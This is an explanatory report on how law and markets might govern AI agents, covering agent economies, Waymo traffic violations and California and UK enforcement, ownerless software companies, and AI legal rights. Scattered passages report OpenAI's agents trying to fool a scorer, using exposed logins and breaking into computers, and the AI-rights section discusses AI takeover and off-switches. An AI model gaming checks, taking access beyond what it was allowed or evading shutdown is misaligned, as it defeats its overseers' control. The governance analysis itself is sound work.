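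Halts also cause problems. On 24 August 2015 they went off more than a thousand times, and traders found it hard to value funds when the shares inside them had stopped trading. A more basic limitation is that halts respond only to sudden price movements. If two programs have learned to charge $1.78 and keep doing so, they will never trigger a limit on price changes. Venues need another kind of rule to deal with steady prices like these. Fish and colleagues mention research on how an online marketplace might be designed to reduce the harm from learned collusion.

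A halt also works only if all trading passes through a few places that can refuse it. No single exchange could stop all the agents that bargain by email or on many websites.

### A separate economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposes building markets for AI agents before the agents start trading in them. It defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets where agents deal with one another. It classifies these economies by whether people designed them on purpose or they emerged as people started using agents, and by how permeable they are, meaning how far events inside can affect the human economy and vice versa.

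| | Mostly sealed | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Some separation arises by itself, for instance because people and agents find it hard to trade with one another | Agents simply join the existing economy |
| Intentional | A closed market for testing agents, perhaps before they may work in high-risk fields | A designed market with controlled links to the outside |

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for an emergent and permeable economy, in which something like the Flash Crash could spread beyond the agents' markets. They want an intentional one that is not completely sealed, because a market that nothing could enter or leave would be useless to people. But no single actor can decide how permeable it is. Even if a bank kept its agents inside the sandbox, the separation would weaken every time another firm let its agents trade outside.

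One way to control the links between agent markets and the human economy would be to give agents their own currency for paying one another and have people oversee its exchange for ordinary money. If prices among the agents collapsed, people could slow or stop the exchange before the losses reached anyone's bank account. This resembles a trading halt, but agents could keep trading with one another while the exchange was closed.

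The currency could also make bargaining fairer. Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which everyone starts with the same amount and bids for what they want. Suppose two people's assistants want the same hotel room and each has 100 credits. The first person wants to be near the beach and the second doesn't much mind, so the first assistant pays the second 20 credits to give way. The first person now has the room and 80 credits, and the second has 120 credits to spend on something else. By Dworkin's standard, the result is fair if neither person would rather have what the other ended up with, including the unspent credits.

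In Project Deal, everyone started with the same $100 and people with the stronger model still got better prices, which is a warning about this scheme. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. They also expect assistants to haggle faster and more often than people could, which would multiply any small advantage. They note that people without an agent would need some other way to have their wishes counted. Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour when language models bid in auctions. This raises a further problem, because if bidders learn to hold back, their bids no longer show how much anyone wants the room.

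A more ambitious proposal is the "mission economy", a market in which agents earn credits for work towards a public goal, such as dealing with climate change or a pandemic. Tomašev and colleagues think agents may be easier to steer by such rewards than people are, because human motives are more complicated. They also list critics' objections to missions in human economies, for example that governments may pick the wrong winners or pursue one goal at the expense of another.

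The agents may also find ways to collect the credits without doing the work. OpenAI's agents on the message board spent days trying to fool a scorer that could only give them marks. A market that paid them would give them at least as much reason to cheat.

### Who would run it

*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes dividing the governance of agent markets among several bodies. Marketplaces would issue digital certificates to agents that had kept their agreements, and other agents would check these certificates before dealing with them. Regulators could withdraw a certificate and might make it illegal to deal with an unregistered agent. Governments and international organisations would help set the missions. Because no person could follow all the transactions, "oversight agents" would monitor them, although Tomašev and colleagues say these agents would need the support of wider institutions.

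Under the scheme, agents would refuse to trade with any agent that lacked a valid certificate. People would decide on this sanction and machines would carry it out. The agents on OpenAI's message board had no sanction as strong, since any of them could post under a new name. But somebody has to decide which agents deserve a certificate, and a marketplace that earns a fee on every sale may be reluctant to expel its busiest traders. Sharing out credits equally would also require checking that nobody collects twice. Tomašev and colleagues mention iris scans as one method, but many people would refuse them.

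Baronchelli expects a less orderly outcome than the single sovereign Hobbes saw as the cure for disorder. He thinks a few large platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide the powers among different institutions, as financial markets do. He suggests asking whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

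After the flash crash of May 2010, exchanges cancelled trades in which some investors had sold shares for almost nothing. A tenant whose landlord's software has learned never to undercut the building next door has no similar remedy, because no exchange handled the lease and no one broke a rule.

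## Driverless cars that break traffic law

One night in September 2025, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, saw a car make an illegal U-turn in front of them. They pulled it over and found no one at the wheel to charge. The car was a taxi from Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The police didn't issue a ticket because, as the department said in a post quoted by Newsday (2025), its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'".

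### Why there was no one to ticket

California designed its traffic penalties for people with driving licences. Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that officers had to issue a citation to a licensed person, and that it then counted against that person's licence. This works fairly well on people, who slow down when they are close to losing their licence, but a Waymo car doesn't have one.

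The car was outside the law in two senses. It had broken the ban on U-turns, which still applied, and there was no one to issue the penalty to.

The state did have power over the company, because driverless taxis need a permit to operate in California. Waymo's former rival Cruise lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a human operator, according to a background paper from the California State Assembly. But no regulator would close a taxi service over one U-turn, and California had no penalty suited to such a small offence.

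### A notice to the manufacturer

The legislature had already seen the problem. AB 1777, a bill from its 2023–24 session, lets police address a notice to the company behind the self-driving technology, which the rules call the manufacturer. It took effect on 1 July 2026. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) and the regulations behind it set out the procedure:

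1. An officer sees a car break the state's Vehicle Code or a local traffic rule while its self-driving system is on.
2. The officer fills in a notice with the alleged violation, the time, the place and the number plate. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers, or hands it to someone from the company who has come to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV.
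3. The company forwards the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous.
4. The DMV reviews the incident. It can demand video, sensor data and a record of the car's steering and braking commands.
5. The DMV decides whether to do anything about the company's permit.

The notice doesn't carry a fine. Land Line reported critics' complaints that AB 1777 did not specify what would happen to a company that received one. The legislature left that to the DMV. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which governs commercial service, the DMV can reduce the number of cars, restrict them to certain areas, roads, weather or hours, or require a human on board. It can also suspend or revoke the permit. But the regulation has no schedule of penalties, so a company cannot look up what penalty to expect for repeated illegal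 U-turns. The DMV is more specific about paperwork in its memo, where it warns that a company that forwards a notice late may lose its permit.

Still, a fixed fine would probably achieve less, because Alphabet has far more reason to avoid losing access to a city's roads than to avoid paying a few hundred dollars. A ticket may improve one driver, but a notice is evidence about the whole fleet, since every Waymo car on the same software would presumably make the same turn. Groveman gave a similar reason for sending notices to the manufacturer, which is the only party that can correct the driving.

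The new rules also let officials act before anyone has worked out who was at fault. Under the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), local emergency officials can close an area by sending an electronic message, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Like a trading halt, the order applies to every machine in the area.

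CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* reports that state senator Dave Cortese, who wants stricter limits on remote operators, doubted the rules would change much in the short term. He may have been right about the notices. The strongest action since July has come through the DMV's power over permits.

### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The company stopped its freeway service, recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles for a software update, and began returning cars to freeways in late July.

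On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Officers had to block its path with their vehicles.

The DMV banned driverless Waymo cars from all California freeways on 11 November. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and pointed out that the latest incidents came after Waymo's earlier corrections, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban has no end date. Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and the DMV will then review the evidence. Waymo still runs its taxis on ordinary streets, but it also suspended freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

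The state can stop these machines within days, but the patrol officers on Interstate 280 could not wait that long. Their only immediate means of control was to put a car in the way.

### Britain names someone in advance

The United Kingdom requires someone to be responsible for a car before it may drive itself. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which Parliament passed in May 2024, the responsible minister may authorise a vehicle if it can travel "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it. Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, named in a public register. This entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent, and it has general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to the standard. According to SCL's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, it will be the car's developer or perhaps the software supplier.

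If a British constable saw an authorised car make an illegal U-turn, the register would show whom to contact. The minister could demand information from the company, and could vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation because of that one infraction. A car with nobody in the driving seat also needs a licensed operator to watch for problems and deal with them. Using a car on the road with neither a driver nor this oversight is a crime, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if somebody dies as a result.

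The Act also covers private cars, in which someone may be sitting in the driver's seat while the car drives itself. The UK Parliament's Act calls this person the "user-in-charge". Suppose she is reading a book when the car runs a red light. She has committed no offence, because the immunity covers anything that arises from the way the car is driven. There are exceptions:

- The car has asked her to take over, and the time it gave her has run out. Even then she keeps her immunity if the offence happened because the car failed to cope safely with her lack of response, as the rules require it to.
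- She has tampered with the car so that it drives itself where it has no authorisation to.
- The offence is about something other than the driving, such as an unpaid toll, or a car that she left parked illegally. Being drunk in the driver's seat would also still be an offence.

She also commits a new offence if she switches the system on when any careful user would have seen that the car was in a dangerous state.

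No one is guilty of running the red light in this example. The law has replaced the driver's offence with a company's duty to the regulator. Insurers pay victims for the damage whether or not anyone is convicted. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds that if a company has failed to meet a requirement, the minister can order it to make amends for as little as "annoyance".

Nobody knows yet how well this works. The immunity was not in force when the Act became law, according to the UK Parliament's annotated text (2024). Carrilho wrote on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that the government aims to have the full scheme in place in 2027.

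### The school buses of Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be about to cross. In autumn 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta did not stop. The news led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check camera footage from its own buses. None of its bus drivers had reported a problem with Waymo, but the footage showed the company's cars repeatedly passing stopped buses since August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

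Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates had dealt with the problem. The district replied that there had been five more violations since the letter, School Bus Fleet reported. On 20 November it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo refused because it believed an update of 17 November had made its cars better than human drivers around buses. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

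The district had documented 23 violations by 23 January 2026, including some after the recall, according to Education Week (2026). Another followed on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, bringing the total to at least 24.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, opened an evaluation in October 2025, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation the following January. The NTSB has no enforcement power, but companies usually adopt its recommendations. It says it is still investigating the incidents and has not yet determined their probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take one to two years, so it may not appear until 2028.

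Waymo told Axios that its cars might slow down or stop for a bus at first and then keep going. This suggests the software contained some version of the rule but let the cars move off before it was safe. Such a fault is harder to repair than a missing rule, and the engineers seem to have thought more than once that they had repaired it. They also wrongly believed they had fixed the freeway problem. A software update can correct thousands of cars overnight, which a ticket cannot do for human drivers, but regulators would be wise to test any fix that a company announces.

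### Who decides which rules to bend

Human drivers routinely break traffic law in small ways, such as going slightly over the speed limit when everyone else does or crossing a solid line to get round a parked van. Other drivers expect this and honk at anyone who holds them up, so these habits are norms enforced by sanctions. A driverless car that strictly obeyed the code would sit behind the van until it moved. To follow local custom, it would have to break the law, and somebody has to decide how far it may go.

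California's regulation gives manufacturers considerable discretion. A manufacturer must certify that its system will obey the traffic code "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the people in the car or others on the road. Swerving over a line to avoid a cyclist obviously qualifies, but passing the van qualifies only if waiting behind it is dangerous. Speeding is harder to classify, because a car that drives much more slowly than the traffic around it can also be a danger, and an engineer could defend many local driving habits on that ground. The regulation doesn't specify which rules may be broken or how large the gain in safety must be, so the manufacturer decides first and the DMV can object later.

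The British Act is flexible in a different way, because it counts a car as travelling "legally" if its risk of committing an infraction is "acceptably low", and the minister decides what is acceptable. The minister must put the principles for judging safety before Parliament, but the Act does not require the same for infractions. The public may therefore never learn whether the cars are in effect allowed to speed a little.

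Among human drivers, thousands of people decide when traffic law can be broken, including the officers who ignore someone doing 33 in a 30 zone, whereas a company can decide once for its whole fleet. It would be reasonable to require manufacturers to publish the exceptions they build in, so that a city can object before the cars arrive.

Custom is also a poor guide in some places, where a car that copied other drivers could learn to pass stopped school buses. In one incident that the NTSB examined, six vehicles passed the stopped school bus, and the board's map identifies only one of them as self-driving, according to School Bus Fleet.

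Sometimes nobody seems to have chosen the rule a car follows. In its June 2026 recall filing, quoted by Freedom Bunker, Waymo said one cause of the construction-zone incidents was that its cars were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Presumably no engineer decided that a row of cones should matter less than some other hazard. This ranking is not a human custom either, since people rarely drive into roadworks at speed.

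Three cars that run the same software can make the same mistake without responding to each other, so the fact that three of them entered the same closure on Route 101 does not show that they follow a rule of their own. Such a rule would be a convention, which depends on what its members expect of one another. Waymo could check for one by replaying one car's recorded approach in a simulator with the other two removed. If the car still enters the closure, the cars share a fault and have no convention.

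This could change as the fleets grow. Waymo already has more than 1,000 taxis in Los Angeles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). If human drivers learn that these cars always give way, they may start to push in front of them. Local driving custom would then depend partly on how a company sets its cars to drive.

### Fewer crashes and many violations

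Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers do, and 82% fewer with any injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars. The falling rate suggests that the cars are improving, but it does not show how they compare with human drivers.

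CNN found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly drove dangerously, for instance by running red lights or heading into oncoming traffic, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo called the problems largely isolated. CNN's count is hard to interpret without the distance driven. The Assembly's paper puts Waymo's total from 2023 onwards at 61.5 million miles, and human drivers would also run many red lights over that distance.

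The low crash rate and the violations are compatible, because most violations hurt nobody. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out that none of the school-bus incidents involved a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). But 23 illegal passes without a collision are weak evidence of safety. Even if one illegal pass in nine hit a child, there would still be about a 7% chance of no collisions in 23 passes. The true risk is surely far smaller than one in nine, but measuring it would take many more illegal passes, which would put children at risk.

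Cars with a low average crash rate can also drive badly in particular places. Waymo had offered freeway rides for only about a year, with long interruptions, so most of the driving behind its crash figures probably took place on ordinary streets. Those figures are therefore weak evidence about the danger to freeway road workers. This is a good argument for restrictions as narrow as California's. If the DMV had taken all of Waymo's taxis off the road, many passengers would have gone back to human drivers, who crash more often if Waymo's figures are roughly right.

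## Software without an owner, and legal status for machines

The police in San Bruno had nobody to ticket, but they knew the car belonged to Waymo. The law is much harder to apply to a machine with no owner, and programmers have been discussing how to build such a machine since at least 2013.

That year Mike Hearn, a Google engineer who also worked on the software behind the digital currency Bitcoin, gave a talk about driverless taxis that own themselves. Reason's *The Coming Robotic World* describes the idea. Passengers pay the car directly in bitcoin, and the car pays for its own fuel and repairs. It can charge less than a taxi company because no shareholder takes a profit. When it has saved enough, it buys a second car, gives it a copy of its program and lends it some money. Once the second car has repaid the loan, it owns itself too.

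Britain would not allow this car on the road, because every self-driving vehicle there must have a named company responsible for it. But a program that sells data storage doesn't have to be registered as a car does, and most of the serious discussion has been about such programs.

### How a program can hold money

A bank identifies a customer before it opens an account, but Bitcoin has no such step. A Bitcoin balance is an entry in a blockchain, a public ledger copied across thousands of computers. Anyone who has the matching private key (a long secret number) can spend the balance, because the network checks that the right key signed the payment but not who or what used the key.

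A program can therefore create a key and never reveal it. On an ordinary computer, whoever runs the computer can still copy the key from its memory. Some processors have a sealed area that even the computer's operator is not meant to be able to read. A program that creates its key there comes closer to having a wallet that no person controls, provided the chip works as its maker claims.

The other method needs no secret key. It uses a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain itself that can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. If its programmers give up the power to amend it, nobody can change those rules, including them. Such a contract is the hardest kind of software to control, but it does nothing until somebody sends it a transaction. Running a language model on a blockchain would be far too expensive, so an agent that can plan and bargain has to run on a computer that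 belongs to somebody.

Reason's own example is a program that keeps a dead person's website online. It checks that the site is up, registers domain names, moves the files when necessary and resells spare storage to pay its bills. The program could last a long time without breaking even. If it started with $6,000, spent $500 a month and earned $300, it would run for 30 months with no one looking after it.

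The same arrangement would suit a criminal. Reason mentions CryptoLocker, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded payment to unlock them. People ran CryptoLocker and collected the money, but a program could do both itself and spend the money on its next attack.

### What it still has to rent

The self-funding agents built so far have been less independent than advertised. The best known is Truth Terminal, a language model that Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander, set up to post on the social network X. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and strangers later sent it tokens that were worth millions on paper. But Ayrey looked after the wallet and chose which posts to publish, so the program still had a human manager.

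Automaton, which the start-up Conway Research released in February 2026, goes further. It creates its own wallet when it first runs, pays for its own computing and stops when the money runs out. Even so, a person has to start it and give it its first funds, and it then rents nearly everything it needs. Any program of this kind depends on several suppliers:

- Hosting. A cloud company can close an account within minutes. Smaller providers that accept digital currency may ask fewer questions, but they also own machines that somebody can unplug.
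- A language model. The developer of a commercial model can cut off a customer. An agent can avoid this by running a model that anyone can download, if it can pay for the hardware.
- Exchanges. Most landlords and repair shops want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert digital currency generally have to identify their customers. The companies behind the main digital dollars can also freeze a balance.
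- People. Somebody has to change the tyres on Hearn's taxi, and somebody has to sign for deliveries.

These suppliers give people several ways to stop an ownerless program, as long as they can tell what their customer is. They may not be able to tell if an agent hires a human to open the account, or uses login details that somebody has left exposed on the internet, as OpenAI's agents did.

### A company with no members

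Money alone does not let a program own a house or sue a customer who refuses to pay. For that it needs a legal person, and the law professor Shawn Bayern thinks that American law already offers one. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, starts from the limited liability company, or LLC, a common and very flexible type of company whose owners are called members. The method has four steps:

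1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder gives it an operating agreement, the private contract that governs the company, under which it does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and its equipment to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The program controls a company, which is a legal person and can own property, sign contracts and go to court. For most practical purposes, the program can therefore act as if it were a legal person itself.

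The last step is the difficult one, because a company without members would normally have to close. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But Bayern (2019) points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change or remove. New York's statute sets 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides.

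The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagrees. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same statute describes when a company may continue without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members. Such rules exist mainly so that lawyers can set up companies before a client needs one, and no legislature seems to have written them with software in mind.

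Bayern's argument about the wording is stronger than Scherer's, but Scherer's other objection, that courts would find the result absurd and refuse to accept it, is harder to dismiss. Bayern answers with an example in which a robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. The neighbours have suffered no obvious wrong, and it would be odd to let the seller keep the money and get the house back. This is a good reason not to undo the sale, but little reason to let the company carry on, since a judge could leave the sale alone and order the company to close. Bayern accepts that the state could still regulate such a company or seek to dissolve it, though winding it up might take years. He also wrote that some of these questions would have no answers until such companies existed.

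If courts did insist that an LLC have members, founders could supply members with no real control. A founder can set up two LLCs that own each other, then leave both. Or a founder can pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 votes for any change, and pay 20 of them to promise always to vote no. That leaves at most 980 votes for any change, so none can pass and the program keeps control. A dishonest founder could also list a false name, because operating agreements are private and hardly anyone checks them.

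LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts most of Bayern's reading of the law and is alarmed by it. He expects software-run companies to do best in crime, because a program is hard to catch and impossible to imprison. One of his examples is a program that matches killers with customers from behind an anonymous LLC. He also doubts that any government could stop this. American states compete for the fees they earn from registering companies, and most will register a company without knowing who controls it. A company can also easily move to another state. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their real owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

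Anonymous ownership seems more dangerous than an LLC having no members. Criminals already use shell companies with human owners, and a program could use one too, without Bayern's techniques. A register of real owners would help against both criminals and programs, but a rule that every LLC must have a member would mostly produce members like the 1,000 strangers.

### A group that could be sued and code that no one owned

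American courts have dealt with two simpler attempts to put software beyond anyone's control, though they have not ruled on a company like Bayern's. The first attempt involved a trading service that ran on smart contracts. In 2021 its founders handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), later named Ooki DAO, in which holders of a certain digital token vote on changes to the code. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO for offering trades that only registered firms may offer.

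Ooki DAO had no office and no directors, so the commission delivered the court papers through the help box on the DAO's website and a post on its discussion forum. In December 2022 a federal judge in San Francisco accepted this method of delivery and held that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, which covers clubs and other groups that never registered as companies. Nobody defended it in court. In June 2023 the court ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

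Bayern had seen this danger for memberless companies, which he thinks would lose every case by default unless they were able to hire a lawyer. But the judge could treat Ooki DAO as an association because people held its tokens and voted. Hearn's taxi has no voters, and it is hard to see who would count as its members.

The other case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, was about code that no voters controlled. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that pools many people's digital currency and pays it out so outsiders cannot match a withdrawal to a deposit. North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money, and in 2022 the Treasury sanctioned it, making it illegal for Americans to use. Two years earlier, its developers had given up their power to change the main contracts.

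Six users sued over the sanctions. The sanctions law lets the Treasury block "property" in which a foreign person or group has an interest. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because no one could own them or keep anyone else from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

The ruling interprets only one statute, from 1977, which Congress could amend to cover ownerless code. The authorities could also prosecute the people who wrote Tornado Cash. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The conviction fits Gervais's view that the law controls machines through people, but the contracts still work as before.

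Tornado Cash also differs from the machine groups described so far because people wrote its rules and anyone can read them. But nobody can reset it, whereas an experimenter could reset the agents in the naming game.

### Teubner's partial status

Nearly all agents have an owner or operator, and courts usually ask whether that person is to blame. The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner thinks the answer will increasingly be no. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* ("Digital legal subjects?", 2019), he proposes giving agents a limited legal status, so that somebody can be held liable for an agent's own wrong decisions.

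Suppose a wholesaler has promised to deliver vaccines and lets a software agent choose the route. The agent picks a cheap carrier without proper refrigeration, and the vaccines spoil. If an employee had done this, German contract law would treat the employee's fault as the wholesaler's. But most German lawyers hold that software cannot act in the legal sense, so a court may look only at what the wholesaler did. If the wholesaler chose and supervised the agent properly, the customer bears the loss. Teubner would treat the agent as the wholesaler's assistant in law, with just enough legal status to commit a breach. The agent would not own property, and the wholesaler would pay the damages.

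Teubner would count software as autonomous, and give it this status, if it chooses between alternatives, weighs several criteria in doing so, and makes choices that its programmer can neither predict nor explain afterwards. The software would not need to be conscious or have feelings. Koops, Hildebrandt and Jaquet-Chiffelle (2010) point out in *Bridging the Accountability Gap* that the idea of a limited legal person is not new, since many legal systems already treat funds and even ships as persons for some purposes.

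A simpler remedy would be strict liability, which makes operators pay for damage whether or not they were at fault, as the law does for some dangerous installations. Teubner thinks this misunderstands the risk, because agents usually cause harm through bad decisions, such as spreading a damaging claim about a competitor, rather than through accidents like explosions. A court has to judge whether such a decision was unlawful before anyone should pay. Existing strict liability rules also tend to exclude purely financial losses, which agents mostly cause. A legislature could write broader rules, though, and the victim of the spoiled vaccines would be equally well off under either scheme.

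Teubner's proposal for groups of agents is more unusual. When many agents are linked, it may be impossible to tell which one acted, and giving each of them a legal status no longer helps. He would have the law create a risk pool and require everyone whose agents take part to join it. In the earlier example of the 200 firms' recruitment agents, a rejected applicant could claim against the pool without proving which firm's agent started the drift towards "his". But careful firms would pay for careless ones, which would give each firm less reason to be careful.

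All of this still requires an operator who can pay. The legal status Teubner proposes would not get a pedestrian compensated after being hit by a taxi that owns itself, unless the taxi had savings or insurance.

### Electronic persons and the empty pocket

In 2016 a committee of the European Parliament suggested making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", with rights and duties, including a duty to pay for any damage they caused. In February 2017 the full Parliament asked the European Commission to consider the idea as a long-term option.

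More than 150 experts in robotics, law and related fields signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018. One of them, the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, accused manufacturers of trying to escape responsibility for their machines. The Commission did not take it up, and in 2020 the Parliament itself stated that AI systems should not have legal personality.

*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) supports Sharkey's point. A cab had hit a pedestrian in New York. It belonged to one of ten companies that William Carlton had set up, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that the company's lack of money was not enough reason to make Carlton pay personally. A manufacturer could use electronic persons the same way, by making each robot liable for its own accidents and leaving it with no money to pay damages.

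American lawmakers have the same worry about AI companies, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. This worry is a strong argument against a legal status that replaces the maker's liability, but a much weaker one against a status that leaves the maker liable, particularly if the machine must carry insurance.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but that identifiable humans must own. It can make contracts, hold property and be sued. It acts in law only when an AI presents the company's digital certificate. The owners first give the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass on limited powers to other agents. Unlike the signatures on OpenAI's message board, the certificate would be traceable to an owner, who might have to pay for harm he could reasonably have prevented.

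Besides identifying the owner, Arbel and colleagues want to influence AI systems directly, because owners cannot watch everything their agents do. But agents copy themselves, merge and vanish, so a penalty may miss the one that misbehaved. Their solution relies on self-interest, since an AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that shares the certificate with an agent whose goals differ from its own may lose everything, so it has a reason to screen and audit other agents. A-corps that do this badly would run out of money. Those that survive should each behave like a single actor with stable goals, so a fine would hurt whoever made the decision.

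The reasoning assumes that agents cannot get computing power outside the A-corp, but OpenAI's agents used computers they had broken into. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough and that the law would have to require A-corps. Companies that rent out computing power would then presumably have to refuse any agent without an A-corp.

### Rights as a reason to keep the peace

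Two of the same scholars, Salib and Goldstein (2026), make the bolder claim in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people would be safer if AI systems that could seriously threaten humanity had some legal rights. They propose the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries, which companies already have.

They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, although both would be better off at peace. The figures in the table are invented. The first number in each cell is the AI's gain and the second is the humans'.

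| | Humans keep the peace | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| AI attacks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If humans keep the peace, the AI gets 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If humans attack, it gets 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack and each gets 1. According to Salib and Goldstein, current law leaves humans and AIs in roughly this position, because an AI that cannot own anything or enforce a promise has little to gain from peace.

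Rights would let the two sides make small trades repeatedly. Suppose this trade raises each side's payoff from peace by 2, to 5. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4, so neither side has a reason to attack first.

In these figures, a side that expects an attack still does better to fight (1) than to stay peaceful (0), so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Each side has to believe that the other won't attack, and small deals may help build that belief because neither side risks much on any one of them.

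Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think the scheme fails for a more basic reason. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask readers to imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all of the big decisions, and require the humans who live there to obey. Nobody can say when this arrangement would end, but it would end, because the mice couldn't enforce it.

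They also reject the hope that AI systems would respect human property to keep a good reputation with one another. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen does not look like a thief to other farmers. Machines could likewise have strict property rules among themselves that do not protect human property. They might also be able to inspect each other's workings to check that a promise was sincere, which people could not do. This would be a parallel machine society with its own rule of law, and humans would be outside it.

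Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect saying that the numbers in the table would change. An AI that could win easily would get far more than 4 from attacking, and trade with slow and comparatively stupid humans would add far less than 2. If they are right about how large the gap in ability will become, no legal arrangement would protect people, including rights for machines. Salib and Goldstein's case is more persuasive for a period in which AI systems are dangerous but still need things that people own, such as power stations and chip factories. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and AI systems that used it to accumulate property would be in a stronger position when it ended.

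Another objection to AI rights is that they might include a right not to be switched off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights often conflict, and that the ways courts balance them could also justify shutting down a dangerous system. But hearings take weeks, and OpenAI's agents carried out an entire attack in days. So an off-switch would be of little use unless people could stop the system first and hold the hearing afterwards.

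### The states that have said no

Scholars still debate whether machines should have legal status, but some American states have already ruled it out. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) lists four with bans in force at the start of September: Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026). Legislators have introduced similar bills in a total of twelve states. Tennessee's bill passed by votes of 26–6 and 93–2 and reached the governor in April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), though The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed it as pending in June. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its own bill by 94 to 2 in March, but Oklahoma is not among the four states with bans.

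Idaho's law was mainly a response to campaigns for animal rights and the rights of nature, with AI included almost as an afterthought. The newer bills focus on AI. Those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin declare AI systems "non-sentient" and bar them from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which summarises a report on the bills, found that many share almost the same text and face almost no organised opposition. It lists their main motives as religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable.

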